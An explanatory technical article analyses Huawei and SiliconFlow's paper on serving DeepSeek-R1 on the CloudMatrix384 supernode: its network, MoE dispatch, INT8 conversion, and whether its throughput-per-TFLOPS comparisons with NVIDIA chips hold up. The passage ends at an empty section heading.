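# Huawei's CloudMatrix384 and its performance serving DeepSeek-R1

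## The machine, the model and the paper

CloudMatrix384 is a computer that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, built out of 384 of its own Ascend 910C AI chips. In June 2025 Huawei and a Chinese startup, SiliconFlow, published *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, in which they report that the machine runs the language model DeepSeek-R1 with more output per unit of peak computing power than published results show for NVIDIA's H100 and H800 chips. (Chip for chip, without that adjustment, most of the NVIDIA results they cite are higher.)

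The claim drew notice because US export rules in 2025 kept NVIDIA's best chips out of China and kept Huawei away from the most advanced chip factories. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System* (2025), a blog post, linked the US controls on NVIDIA's H20 chip to large Chinese technology companies turning to the 910C. In his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, repeated his forecast that mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time". Huawei responded by joining many chips into larger machines. If the paper is right, a fast network and well-fitted software can make up for a good part of what the single chip lacks.

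### Serving a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Serving a model means running it for users, and each request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first output token. In decode, it produces the rest step by step, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Prefill and decode place different demands on a chip. Before a chip can multiply anything by the model's weights (the numbers set during training), it has to fetch them from memory. In prefill, it fetches a weight once and applies it to thousands of prompt tokens, so multiplying takes longer than fetching and the chip's arithmetic rate limits the speed. In decode, each request brings only one new token per step, so the chip does very little with each weight it fetches and spends much of its time waiting for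 memory.

*Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (xDeepServe team, 2025), which describes the software behind Huawei's commercial service on the same machine, accordingly calls prefill "compute-bound" and decode "memory-bound". Xu announced two versions of the next Ascend chip along the same lines, one with cheaper memory for prefill and one with faster memory for decode. Decode only tends to be memory-bound, however, and how strongly depends on the model. In the slides *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*, Tan (2025), director of a Huawei software laboratory, still identified memory bandwidth as the bottleneck for DeepSeek's models on Ascend chips, but with a much smaller gap between memory and arithmetic.

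Decode also depends on the KV cache, which stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The model needs these to relate a new token to the earlier ones, and storing them saves the chip from recomputing them at each step. However, the cache takes up more memory with every token, and the chip has to read each request's cache again at every decode step.

Operators soften the memory problem by batching, that is, by advancing many requests together so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. Each step then takes longer, and every user waits longer for the next token. The name for that wait is time per output token, or TPOT. If each request gains one token per TPOT, the relation is simple:

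throughput per chip = requests in the chip's batch ÷ TPOT

In Tan's results, with one request per NPU (Huawei's name for its AI accelerator), TPOT was 34 milliseconds and throughput was about 29 tokens per second. With 96 requests per NPU, TPOT rose to 55 milliseconds and throughput to 1,745 tokens per second. Tan also enlarged the cluster from 64 to 288 between the two runs, so they don't isolate the effect of batching, but it is clear that larger batches raise both throughput and TPOT. A throughput figure therefore means little without the corresponding TPOT. At 50 milliseconds, the limit behind the paper's main decode result, a user receives about 20 tokens per second. The xDeepServe team set a tighter target of 35 milliseconds for most of Huawei's production service.

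### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download its weights. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token because it is a mixture of experts (MoE). Most of its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In R1, each of these layers has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, which processes every token. A small gating function scores the routed experts for each token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the experts' outputs, giving more weight to the routed experts that scored higher.

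At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1's weights alone take up 671 gigabytes, more than five Ascend 910C chips can hold, so an operator has to divide the model among chips. Expert parallelism does this by placing different experts on different chips. Spreading the experts widely also makes better use of each chip. If a chip holds 96 requests in decode, each with one new token, and the model sends each token to eight of 256 experts, the average expert receives three tokens. Fetching a whole expert from memory to process so few tokens leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Pooling the tokens of a hundred such chips raises the average to 300 tokens per expert for the same fetch.

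Spreading the experts of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model across chips creates network traffic. The model represents each token as 7,168 numbers, which take up 14 kilobytes at two bytes each. Sending a token to eight experts on other chips, a step called dispatch, moves about 112 kilobytes, and the results then have to travel back, a step called combine. This happens for every token in nearly every one of the model's 61 layers, and the next layer cannot start until the results are in. The xDeepServe paper reports that dispatch and combine together took at least a quarter of the time spent on the MoE layers. An MoE model needs less arithmetic but more communication, which suits a machine with modest chips and a fast network.

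DeepSeek also reduced R1's memory use with multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the keys and values before storing them in the KV cache. According to Tan's figures, this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3% compared with the standard design, to 70 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens then needs about 290 megabytes, and 96 such conversations need about 28 gigabytes.

### The hardware

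Huawei also sells the hardware as the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, which it launched in March 2025. Xu described CloudMatrix384 as a cloud service that Huawei Cloud built on that product. "SuperPoD" is Huawei's marketing term for what the paper calls a supernode, a group of many accelerators on a network fast enough for them to work as one machine. Tan compared Huawei's machine, which connects 384 accelerators, with NVIDIA's NVL72, which connects 72.

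Each Ascend 910C is a package of two identical compute dies. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying matrices and 48 for simpler element-by-element work. In the paper's first version, Huawei gave the peak rate for 16-bit numbers as 376 trillion arithmetic operations per second (TFLOPS) per die, or 752 per package. Xu and Tan both gave 300,000 TFLOPS for the whole machine, which works out to 781 per package. Rounding probably explains the difference of about 4%.

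The package carries 128 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at up to 3.2 terabytes per second. *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for machines of this kind, lists matching values of 64 gigabytes and 1.6 terabytes per second for each die. It also puts the link between the two dies at 540 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, which is about a sixth of the package's memory bandwidth. The serving software treats the dies as separate workers. At its peak rate, a package would take about 9 milliseconds of a 50-millisecond step to read the 28 gigabytes of KV cache from the example above, not including the time to read the model's weights.

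The 910C has no hardware for FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek designed its models around and that NVIDIA's H100 and H800 handle directly. It does its 8-bit work in INT8, which stores whole numbers, so R1 must be converted to INT8 before it can run at full speed on the chip. Xu promised FP8 support in the next generation, the Ascend 950.

Each node has eight NPUs and four Kunpeng CPUs, Huawei's general-purpose processors. The machine's 48 nodes fill twelve racks, four in each, for a total of 384 NPUs and 192 CPUs. Another four racks contain only network switches.

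Three separate networks run through the machine:

- The Unified Bus (UB) links every NPU and every CPU, and gives each NPU 392 gigabytes per second in each direction. Over it, any NPU can read or write the memory of any other directly. The MoE traffic runs here, as does access to a pool of CPU memory that all the nodes share.
- The RDMA network connects only NPUs, at 50 gigabytes per second each, about an eighth of the UB rate. (RDMA, remote direct memory access, lets one machine write into another's memory without involving its CPU.) It ties the supernode to other supernodes and to servers with the older Ascend 910B. In the paper's design it also carries the KV cache from the NPUs that do prefill to those that do decode.
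- The VPC network, short for virtual private cloud, is the ordinary data-centre network. It handles storage, management and outside traffic through one network card per node.

The paper's case rests heavily on UB. In most clusters a chip communicates quickly with its neighbours in the same server and far more slowly with chips elsewhere. Huawei tried to remove that difference with two tiers of switches. Seven switch chips inside each node connect upwards to the switch racks, each with 448 gigabytes per second of capacity. Together that makes 3,136 gigabytes per second, exactly what eight NPUs can send at full rate, so on paper the NPUs of a node never have to queue for the way out. Huawei and SiliconFlow report that bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% below bandwidth within a node, and give these figures per die:

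| Operation | Bandwidth within a node (GB/s) | Bandwidth between nodes (GB/s) | Delay within a node (µs) | Delay between nodes (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read, NPU to NPU | 167 | 164 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Write, NPU to NPU | 137 | 135 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Read, NPU to CPU | 151 | 147 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Write, NPU to CPU | 110 | 107 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The bandwidth claim holds in every row, but the delay for a small 512-byte message grows by 58% to 73% when it leaves the node. Huawei and SiliconFlow consider this negligible because the increase stays under a microsecond and AI workloads mostly need bandwidth. Tan's timings support this, at least for R1, since one dispatch took 184 microseconds and an extra microsecond would add little to that.

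I would be more careful about what the table leaves out.

Writes between NPUs reached only about 70% of the nominal UB rate of 196 gigabytes per second per die. The table also has no row for hundreds of dies sending at once, as happens under expert parallelism.

### Authorship and versions

Both organisations behind the paper had a stake in its result. Huawei sells the machine, and Xu told the same audience that the company's plan for making money from AI "is focused on hardware". He promised to open-source much of the software around the chips, and software that improves an Ascend chip's performance makes the chip easier to sell. SiliconFlow worked with Huawei to optimise the inference engine (the program that runs the model) and converted R1 to INT8, so the paper's tests of speed and accuracy are partly tests of SiliconFlow's own work.

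The chip's name in the paper changed from "Ascend 910C" in version 2, dated 18 June 2025, to "Ascend 910" in version 3, dated 19 June. The shorter name is ambiguous because Huawei had also used it for a chip launched in 2019. Which chip CloudMatrix384 uses is not in doubt, since both the xDeepServe team and Xu named it as the 910C later in 2025.

The paper's results can also be used to check the chip's peak rate under the shorter name. For prefill, Huawei and SiliconFlow list 5,655 tokens per second per NPU and 3.76 tokens per second per TFLOPS. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,504 TFLOPS, twice the 752 in the first version, as expected for a chip that processes 8-bit numbers at double its 16-bit rate.

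## How CloudMatrix-Infer works, and tests of its parts

CloudMatrix-Infer, the software that runs DeepSeek-R1 on the machine, divides the work among three pools of hardware. One group of NPUs does prefill, another does decode, and the CPU memory of all their nodes forms a shared store for KV caches and model weights. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Zuo, Lin and colleagues at Huawei and SiliconFlow tested it on 256 of the machine's 384 NPUs. They gave 160 to a single decode instance and split the other 96 into six prefill instances of 16 each. Operators can change that ratio to give prefill more capacity for long prompts or decode more for long answers.

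To test the parts, the team timed single operations, such as one exchange of data between dies, and compared the times mostly with published figures for NVIDIA's H800. It also ran ablation tests, which measured the system with and without one technique. These tests can show which techniques help and how much the network contributes, but not how the system performs under live traffic, because they used prompts of uniform length and steady batches.

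### The path of a request

When a request arrives, a background thread in the decode scheduler reserves memory for its KV cache on a decode node and sends the prompt to a lightly loaded prefill instance. That instance checks the shared store for the KV cache of any earlier prompt with the same beginning, loads what it finds over the Unified Bus (UB), and computes the rest. This produces the first output token and a complete KV cache, which then goes to the decode instance.

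The handover uses the slower RDMA network so that it doesn't compete with the MoE traffic that UB carries in every decode step. RDMA is fast enough because each request's cache crosses it only once. The 290 megabytes of cache for a 4,096-token conversation would take about 12 milliseconds over one die's 25-gigabyte-per-second link, which is less than a user's wait for a single token. Transfers could still queue if many decode dies pulled from the same prefill die, so a fixed formula decides which prefill die each decode die pulls from. With 32 prefill dies and 320 decode dies, for example, it would assign ten decode dies to each prefill die.

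In DeepSeek's own deployment, each GPU in a prefill instance computes attention for its own prompts, so a GPU with short prompts sits idle until the longest prompt is finished. CloudMatrix-Infer instead joins the prompts end to end and cuts the result into equal pieces, one per die. Attention relates tokens across a whole prompt, so for that stage the software divides the work by attention head (R1 has 128 heads, which compute independently). This adds two data exchanges per layer. Zuo and colleagues did not test the method separately, so its contribution is unknown.

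### The shared cache

In a chat, each new message comes with the whole conversation so far, and recomputing the KV cache for the old part wastes work. CloudMatrix-Infer stores caches in blocks of 128 to 512 tokens and labels each block with a hash, a short code computed from its tokens and everything before them. Prompts that begin with the same tokens produce the same hashes for the shared blocks, so the store needs only one copy of each. CloudMatrix-Infer normally doesn't store the cache from R1's decode phase. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and applications usually drop the reasoning from the next prompt. This changes the answer's position, and because cached keys and values depend on position, the cache for the answer could not be reused.

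Zuo and colleagues contrast their design with NVIDIA Dynamo and with Mooncake, the system behind Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot. By their account, such systems typically send a request to the node that already holds its cache, because a node reads its own memory at about 256 gigabytes per second and another node's at about 25. Over UB that gap almost disappears, so any NPU can take any request, and holding a popular cache doesn't overload a node.

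The contrast is too sharp for Mooncake, at least. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheduler that estimates, for every prefill node, how long the request would queue and how long its computation would take. Where another node holds a much longer match, the scheduler adds the time to fetch that cache. It then picks the node with the shortest total time. A request can therefore go to a node without the cache, which fetches a copy and keeps it, so popular caches spread through the cluster. The cache's location is one of several factors in Mooncake's choice of node, and a network like UB makes it matter less by shortening the fetch time.

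Zuo and colleagues base the claimed benefit of ignoring cache location on an argument about bandwidth. They did not test a scheduler that ignores cache location against one that considers it. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* reports that Huawei's production scheduler still considers cache status, along with load and prompt length, when it assigns a request for prefill.

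They did measure the cache itself, with 4,096-token prompts:

- When 90% of the prompt tokens came from the cache, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as without caching, and the time to first token fell by 59%, or about 1.5 seconds.
- At 50% reuse, the time to first token fell by 34%. Throughput was 1.42 times the level at 12.5% reuse.

The 50% case is closer to ordinary use. DeepSeek reported a hit rate of 56.3% for its own service, and Qin and colleagues could not get above 55% on an hour of sampled Kimi traffic, even with unlimited cache space. The 90% result also shows that a cache hit still takes time, since prefill took about 44% of the original time with only a tenth of the tokens left to compute.

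Zuo and colleagues then repeated the test with the cache traffic on the ordinary VPC network. Prefill throughput was up to 1.52 times as high with UB as with VPC. This is good evidence that the network caused the gain, because the rest of the system stayed the same. But the VPC network is a weak baseline. It offers 50 gigabytes per second to a whole node of eight NPUs, half of what Qin and colleagues had between nodes in their NVIDIA test cluster. We therefore can't tell from this test how much UB would gain over a good RDMA cluster.

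The same memory pool can hold model weights, so operators can switch models quickly. Zuo and colleagues list 2,560 seconds for eight instances to load a 671-gigabyte model at once from ordinary cloud storage, about 320 seconds through the shared pool, and about 5 seconds once the model is in memory. They call these latencies "illustrative", and the figures appear to be calculated rather than measured, since 2,560 seconds is exactly eight times 320. At the stated storage speed of 2.5 gigabytes per second, a single load should take about 268 seconds.

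### One expert per die

During decode, CloudMatrix-Infer spreads R1's experts over all 320 dies of the instance, which the paper calls EP320. Each die holds one expert in each MoE layer. DeepSeek's H800 deployment used 144 GPUs with three experts on each, and a GPU has to run its experts one after another. Placing one expert on each die avoids this wait, but each die then has to exchange tokens with many more devices than a GPU in DeepSeek's deployment does.

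The 320 places hold 256 routed experts, 32 copies of the shared expert and 32 spare copies of busy routed experts. The shared expert processes every token, while an average routed expert processes 8/256 of them, or one in 32, so splitting the shared expert's work among 32 copies gives each copy the same load as an average routed expert.

The spare copies help handle very uneven loads across experts. In one R1 layer, the xDeepServe team found that the busiest expert received 30 times the mean number of tokens. The whole layer has to wait for the slowest expert, so copying busy experts to other dies sped up a model pass by more than 40% in their test.

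### Faster dispatch and combine

Before dispatch and combine, a basic MoE layer needs another round of communication, in which the dies exchange counts of the tokens each will receive. The amount of data changes at every step, so the CPU has to allocate memory repeatedly. Zuo and colleagues replaced this with two fused operators, FusedDispatch and FusedCombine, each of which does the communication and the surrounding computation in one program on the chip.

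Much of the gain should come from how the fused operators move data. Normally a separate copying engine on the chip sends data to other chips, and it is slow to start. The fused operators instead let the chip's vector cores write directly into another die's memory over UB, and the cores prepare the next token while the previous one is in transit.

The sending die also converts each token to INT8 before dispatch, rather than leaving this to the receiver. This shrinks the token's 7,168 values from 14 kilobytes to 7. The message also includes a scale factor, which the receiver needs to interpret the INT8 values. With padding, this adds half a kilobyte, for a total of 7.5 kilobytes. Sending a token to eight experts therefore moves 60 kilobytes instead of 112. Results are still sent back at the full 14 kilobytes.

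To avoid allocating memory during a step, each die reserves space in advance for the largest delivery it could receive:

buffer size = number of dies × most tokens from one die × message size

With 320 dies and at most 96 tokens from each, dispatch needs 320 × 96 × 7.5 KB, or about 225 megabytes, and combine needs about 420 megabytes. The two need separate buffers because a fast die might otherwise start returning results into memory that a slower die was still reading. Together they use about 1% of a die's 64 gigabytes. (A die with two experts would need twice as much.)

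Zuo and colleagues compared the operators with DeepEP, DeepSeek's communication library, on the H800. Each participant had a batch of 128, and the bandwidth is per die for Huawei and per GPU for NVIDIA:

| Operation | Participants | Time, CloudMatrix384 (µs) | Time, H800 (µs) | Bandwidth, CloudMatrix384 (GB/s) | Bandwidth, H800 (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | 8 | 116 | 163 | 71 | 46 |
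| Dispatch | 64 | 141 | 186 | 58 | 40 |
| Dispatch | 256 | 152 | 194 | 54 | 39 |
| Combine | 8 | 118 | 318 | 131 | 46 |
| Combine | 64 | 150 | 353 | 103 | 41 |
| Combine | 256 | 149 | 360 | 103 | 40 |

Huawei's machine was faster than the H800s in every case, and its combine at 256 participants took well under half the time. The lead comes from its higher network bandwidth, which it used less fully. For dispatch at 256 participants, a Huawei die used about 28% of its 196 gigabytes per second, while the H800s used 78% of their 50 gigabytes per second. Huawei's dispatch bandwidth also fell by about a quarter between 8 and 256 participants, which Zuo and colleagues acknowledge as a scaling bottleneck. They didn't report a test at 320 participants, the size their decode instance uses.

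The same operations take longer inside a running decode step. xDeepServe reports average times on 288 dies of 234 microseconds for dispatch and 312 for combine, with worst cases of 1,231 and 2,939. These numbers are not directly comparable because the communication software and batch size were different. The times vary widely because dispatch cannot finish until the slowest die has completed its attention work, and combine has to wait for the busiest expert. A benchmark of the operator alone leaves out most of that waiting.

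### Overlapping two microbatches

Even with fast operators, a die's cores would be idle for part of each exchange. CloudMatrix-Infer therefore splits a batch into two microbatches and processes both at once, an idea taken from DeepSeek.

In decode, one microbatch goes through attention while the other goes through the MoE layer, and then they swap. Attention needs more computation, so it gets 16 of the die's 24 matrix cores and 32 of its 48 vector cores, and the MoE path gets the rest. With 96 requests per NPU and 4,096 tokens of context, each path takes about 600 microseconds, so neither waits long for the other. Overlapping the microbatches this way raised decode throughput by 5.8% to 9.4%.

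Prefill gained much more, 23% to 31%. In prefill, the software gives each type of hardware a separate job. Matrix cores do the heavy multiplication, vector cores sort the tokens and add up results, and the copying engines move the data. The copying engines are slow to start, but this matters little when the transfers are large. On the H800, DeepSeek has to set aside some of the GPU's general-purpose cores for communication. Decode probably gained less because both microbatches share the same kinds of core. Each stage runs more slowly on part of the die, which offsets much of the time saved.

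### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction (MTP) lets a decode step produce more than one token. A small extra module, which DeepSeek released with the model, guesses one token ahead. In the next step, the main model processes the latest confirmed token and the guess together. That step produces two tokens if the guess was right and one if it was wrong.

In a simple implementation, the NPU repeatedly stops to wait for the CPU. The CPU has to start the guessing module and the main model separately, which takes 0.6 to 0.8 milliseconds each time, and between them it has to select tokens and update the sequence lengths. Zuo and colleagues prepared the lengths for the whole step in advance and moved token selection onto the NPU, so the CPU can queue the next program while the current one runs.

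Decode throughput rose by 6% to 49%, with the largest gains at small batch sizes. A small batch leaves arithmetic capacity unused, so checking an extra token per request costs little, whereas in a large batch the extra tokens take up time that the chip would otherwise have used. At 96 requests per NPU, one layer took 1,260 microseconds with MTP and 874 without it, or 44% longer. Assuming that 70% of guesses are right, each step yields 1.7 tokens on average, and the net gain is

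1.7 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 1.18, or about 18%.

By the same calculation, MTP would stop helping at this batch size if fewer than about 44% of guesses were right. The xDeepServe team reports acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for most workloads, well above that threshold.

### Attention and matrix multiplication

Zuo and colleagues also rewrote the attention code to try to use the Ascend chip as fully as NVIDIA's users use theirs. They merged many small operations into two large ones, because each separate operation takes time to start. They also stored the KV cache in the layout that the matrix cores read, so it doesn't have to be converted at every step.

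When arithmetic was the limit, CloudMatrix-Infer's attention kernel reached 65.4% of the Ascend die's peak rate, compared with 66.7% for DeepSeek's kernel on the H800. When memory was the limit, it reached 84.1% of peak bandwidth, compared with 89.6% for DeepSeek's. The Ascend software is therefore nearly as efficient as DeepSeek's, but each percentage is relative to the chip's own peak, so this doesn't mean the chips are equally fast. In the memory test, one Ascend die read 1,346 gigabytes per second, so a package of two would read about 2,700, compared with 3,000 for one H800.

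INT8 matrix multiplication reached 77.4% to 82.7% of a die's peak performance. But every matrix dimension in that test was at least 2,048, and any chip of this kind can multiply large matrices efficiently more easily than small ones.

### INT8 and the accuracy of the converted model

SiliconFlow had to fit R1's numbers into INT8, which allows only 256 different values. To store a group of numbers, the software divides them by a common scale factor and rounds. One very large value in the group requires a large scale factor, so many of the small values round to zero.

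In a language model, these outliers occur mainly in the activations, the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. The xDeepServe team, who converted the same model by a related method, found that activations covered a range 10 to 100 times as wide as that of the weights. A remedy is to shift part of the problem to the weights. Multiplying the weights W by a factor s and dividing the activations X by it leaves their product unchanged, apart from rounding. SiliconFlow's procedure searches for the factor that does the least damage:

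s* = the value of s that minimises ‖Q(W·s)(s⁻¹·X) − W·X‖

Q stands for rounding to INT8, and the expression measures how far the rounded result is from the original. The search happens once, before the model goes into service, so it doesn't slow down requests. Each token's activations get their own scale factor, as does each output channel of the weights. Sensitive parts, such as the gating function that chooses experts, can stay in 16-bit or 32-bit formats. The method, which requires no retraining, also clips extreme weights block by block and adds small corrections for the remaining error.

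To find out whether the conversion had harmed the model, Zuo and colleagues ran it on 16 benchmarks and put the same questions to DeepSeek's official service. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | INT8 on Ascend 910C | DeepSeek's service |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.82 | 91.05 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.66 | 71.77 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.96 | 78.12 |
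| C-SimpleQA (short factual questions in Chinese) | 74.70 | 75.43 |

The INT8 model scored lower on eleven of the sixteen benchmarks and higher on the other five. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The largest drop was 0.73 points on C-SimpleQA, and the largest gain was 2.13 points on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark. I see no sign of serious damage, though without error margins I can't rule out a small loss.

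AIME and CNMO, a Chinese mathematics contest, have so few problems that the score from a single run could be off by several points, so the team ran each 32 times. For MATH-500, SimpleQA and C-SimpleQA, the team used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to mark the answers from both versions. DeepSeek had used versions of GPT-4 as the marker, so on those three tests the INT8 scores are comparable with those from DeepSeek's service in the same experiment, but not with DeepSeek's published scores.

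## Throughput measured against NVIDIA chips

To test the whole system, Zuo and colleagues measured how many tokens per second each chip processed. They assessed prefill and decode separately, on the 96 prefill NPUs and the 160 decode NPUs. For comparison they took published figures for DeepSeek on the H800 and for SGLang, an open-source serving program, on the H100, and did not run the NVIDIA systems themselves. (The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market.)

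| Phase and conditions | System | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, default | CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 3.76 |
| Prefill, default | SGLang on H100 | 6,288 | 3.18 |
| Prefill, perfectly balanced experts | CloudMatrix384 | 6,688 | 4.45 |
| Prefill, perfectly balanced experts | SGLang on H100 | 7,417 | 3.75 |
| Prefill, from execution traces | DeepSeek on H800 | 7,839 | 3.96 |
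| Prefill, production average | DeepSeek on H800 | 4,026 | 2.03 |
| Decode, benchmark | CloudMatrix384 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| Decode, benchmark | SGLang on H100 | 2,172 | 1.10 |
| Decode, from execution traces | DeepSeek on H800 | 2,325 | 1.17 |
| Decode, production average | DeepSeek on H800 | 1,850 | 0.93 |

CloudMatrix384's throughput per chip was about 10% lower than SGLang's on the H100 in both phases, and about 15% lower than in DeepSeek's traces on the H800. It exceeded only DeepSeek's production averages. The paper's claim of higher efficiency depends entirely on the figures in the last column.

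The phases ran separately, so the two Huawei figures don't give the throughput of a working service. At the default rate, the 96 prefill NPUs could process about 133 prompts per second, each 4,096 tokens long. The 160 decode NPUs could produce about 311,000 tokens per second. Both pools would be fully busy only if answers averaged about 2,350 tokens, but the main decode test used 256-token answers. Averaged over all 256 NPUs, the decode output is about 1,200 tokens per second per NPU.

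### Where the NVIDIA figures come from

DeepSeek published 24-hour averages for its own service, covering both R1 and V3, an earlier model with the same architecture. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* repeats these averages, in which each node of eight H800s took in 73,700 tokens per second, including cache hits, and generated 14,800. Removing the 56.3% of input that came from the cache and dividing both rates by eight gives the table's per-chip figures of 4,026 input and 1,850 output tokens per second. A live service handles prompts of varying lengths and changing demand, so these averages are poorly suited to comparison with a benchmark that uses uniform prompts and full batches.

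The other H800 figures are estimates based on DeepSeek's published execution traces, which record when each operation ran on the GPU. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, calculated throughput from these traces in *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025). It found that the prefill trace implied about twice the throughput of DeepSeek's production service.

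LMSYS's own H100 test ran DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster of twelve eight-GPU nodes. The prefill test used four nodes and the decode test used nine, for a total of one more than the cluster had, so these phases did not run together either. LMSYS also placed the experts according to statistics that matched the test data. Its load balancer, which copies busy experts, made decode 2.54 times as fast. LMSYS acknowledged that live traffic would not match the statistics as well, so the H100 figures also somewhat overstate live performance.

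### What the headline figures assume

Zuo and colleagues report a prefill throughput of 5,655 tokens per second with the default configuration. Their abstract gives a higher figure, 6,688, which assumes a perfectly even load on the experts. The abstract doesn't mention this assumption, but the paper later describes the figure as "projected performance".

LMSYS made the same kind of idealised estimate by having the model choose experts at random, which spreads the tokens evenly but makes the output useless. Perfect balance raised throughput by about 18% for both systems, so it makes little difference to the comparison with the H100. The assumption about balance matters more in the comparison with the H800. Zuo and colleagues compared their balanced figure with DeepSeek's trace because they suspected that the trace "may reflect" nearly ideal balance. If the trace came from an ordinary load,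 the default figure would be the right one to compare. Huawei would then be 28% behind per chip and also lose its lead in efficiency, with 3.76 tokens/s per TFLOPS against DeepSeek's 3.96.

The decode figure is arithmetically sound:

96 requests ÷ 0.0494 seconds ≈ 1,943 tokens per second

But the 49.4 milliseconds in this formula depends on the MTP test's assumption that 70% of guesses are right. At 1.7 tokens per step, each step must have taken about 84 milliseconds. That is close to the figure from the MTP test's layer time, about 77 milliseconds for R1's 61 layers. With the same step time, 50% acceptance would give about 1,710 tokens per second at a TPOT of 56 milliseconds, which exceeds the 50-millisecond limit. With 90% acceptance, throughput would be about 2,170 tokens per second.

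SGLang's decode figure involves even more simulation. Instead of running MTP in this test, LMSYS imitated the extra work by doubling the batch size and halving the KV cache length, slowed attention to match DeepSeek's trace, and assumed 70% acceptance. Neither figure counts tokens from guesses that a model actually made and checked.

The systems also differ in time per output token (TPOT). Zuo and colleagues point out that the NVIDIA systems ran batches of 128, compared with 96 on Huawei's machine. But Huawei's machine could not have taken many more requests at this context length, because its TPOT was already within a millisecond of the 50-millisecond limit. They list TPOTs of about 50.2 milliseconds for DeepSeek's trace and 55.6 for SGLang, but dividing each batch size by its throughput gives about 55 and 59 milliseconds. Holding the NVIDIA systems to 50 milliseconds would have required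 smaller batches and reduced their throughput lead.

Huawei's machine compares better in a test with shorter prompts. With prompts of about 2,000 tokens and no MTP, SGLang produced 2,785 tokens per second per H100, which at a batch of 256 means a TPOT of about 92 milliseconds. Huawei's machine, using MTP, produced 2,360 tokens per second per chip, which is 15% less, but its TPOT was about half as long, at 47.4 milliseconds.

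CloudMatrix384's throughput fell sharply when it had to respond faster. With 4,096-token prompts, limiting the time per output token (TPOT) to 30 milliseconds reduced the batch size to 24 and throughput to 974 tokens per second per NPU. At a 15-millisecond limit, the batch size was 8 and throughput was 538, or 28% of the headline figure, though each user received about 67 tokens per second. The 30-millisecond result probably understates what the machine can do, because the achieved TPOT was 24.6 milliseconds, which left room for a larger batch.

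### Tokens per second per TFLOPS

Zuo and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing throughput by the chip's peak 8-bit rate, which is about 1,500 TFLOPS for the Ascend 910C. Their results imply a peak of about 1,980 TFLOPS for the NVIDIA chips, close to the 1,979 that LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists for the H800. The Ascend delivers about 90% of the H100's throughput with about 76% of its peak rate, which gives it an efficiency lead of roughly 18% (0.90 ÷ 0.76).

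Dividing throughput by peak compute is a reasonable way to judge software. A company that cannot buy an H100 can use it to check whether its programmers are wasting the chip it has, which raw throughput doesn't show. In prefill, where arithmetic tends to set the speed, the measure also translates fairly directly into the share of peak compute used. Each of the 37 billion parameters that R1 uses per token needs one multiplication and one addition, or 74 billion operations per token. Leaving attention aside, 3.76 tokens/s per TFLOPS means that the Ascend did useful work at about 28% of its peak rate, compared with about 24% for the H100.

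Dividing throughput by arithmetic capacity is harder to defend for decode. Zuo and colleagues write that memory bandwidth often limits decode, and when it does, a chip's unused arithmetic capacity lowers its score without affecting its speed. The Ascend has nearly as much memory bandwidth as the H100 or H800, 3.2 terabytes per second against 3.35. (The attention test results imply these same figures for the Ascend and the H800.) But the Ascend has less arithmetic capacity, so it has about a quarter more bandwidth per unit of capacity, which would raise its score even if its software were no better.

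NVIDIA's H20 is an extreme case of the same effect. NVIDIA cut the chip's arithmetic sharply to comply with US export rules, to 296 TFLOPS in 8-bit formats, but gave it 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. In LMSYS's test with 4,096-token inputs, a node of eight H20s produced 5,700 output tokens per second. Dividing decode throughput by each resource in turn gives:

| System | Tokens/s per chip | Tokens/s per TFLOPS | Tokens/s per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
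|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 | 1,943 | 1.29 | 607 |
| DeepSeek on H800, traces | 2,325 | 1.17 | 694 |
| SGLang on H100 | 2,172 | 1.10 | 648 |
| DeepSeek on H800, production | 1,850 | 0.93 | 552 |
| SGLang on H20 | 713 | 2.41 | 178 |

Huawei's throughput per unit of memory bandwidth is lower than both of the NVIDIA benchmark results it beats per TFLOPS. Dividing throughput by a resource favours chips that have little of that resource. The H20 is the slowest chip in the table by any ordinary measure, yet it has by far the highest throughput per TFLOPS and by far the lowest per unit of memory bandwidth.

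Memory bandwidth isn't a fair basis for comparison either. Reading the KV cache takes only about 9 of the 84 milliseconds in a step. Reading the weights takes more time, but much of the step also goes to communication, arithmetic and waiting for slower dies. The decode results and the similar utilisation rates in the attention test are consistent with good software on the Ascend. But the ratio of 1.29 to 1.10 doesn't show that Huawei's system is 17% better than SGLang on the H100.

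### Huawei's later measurements

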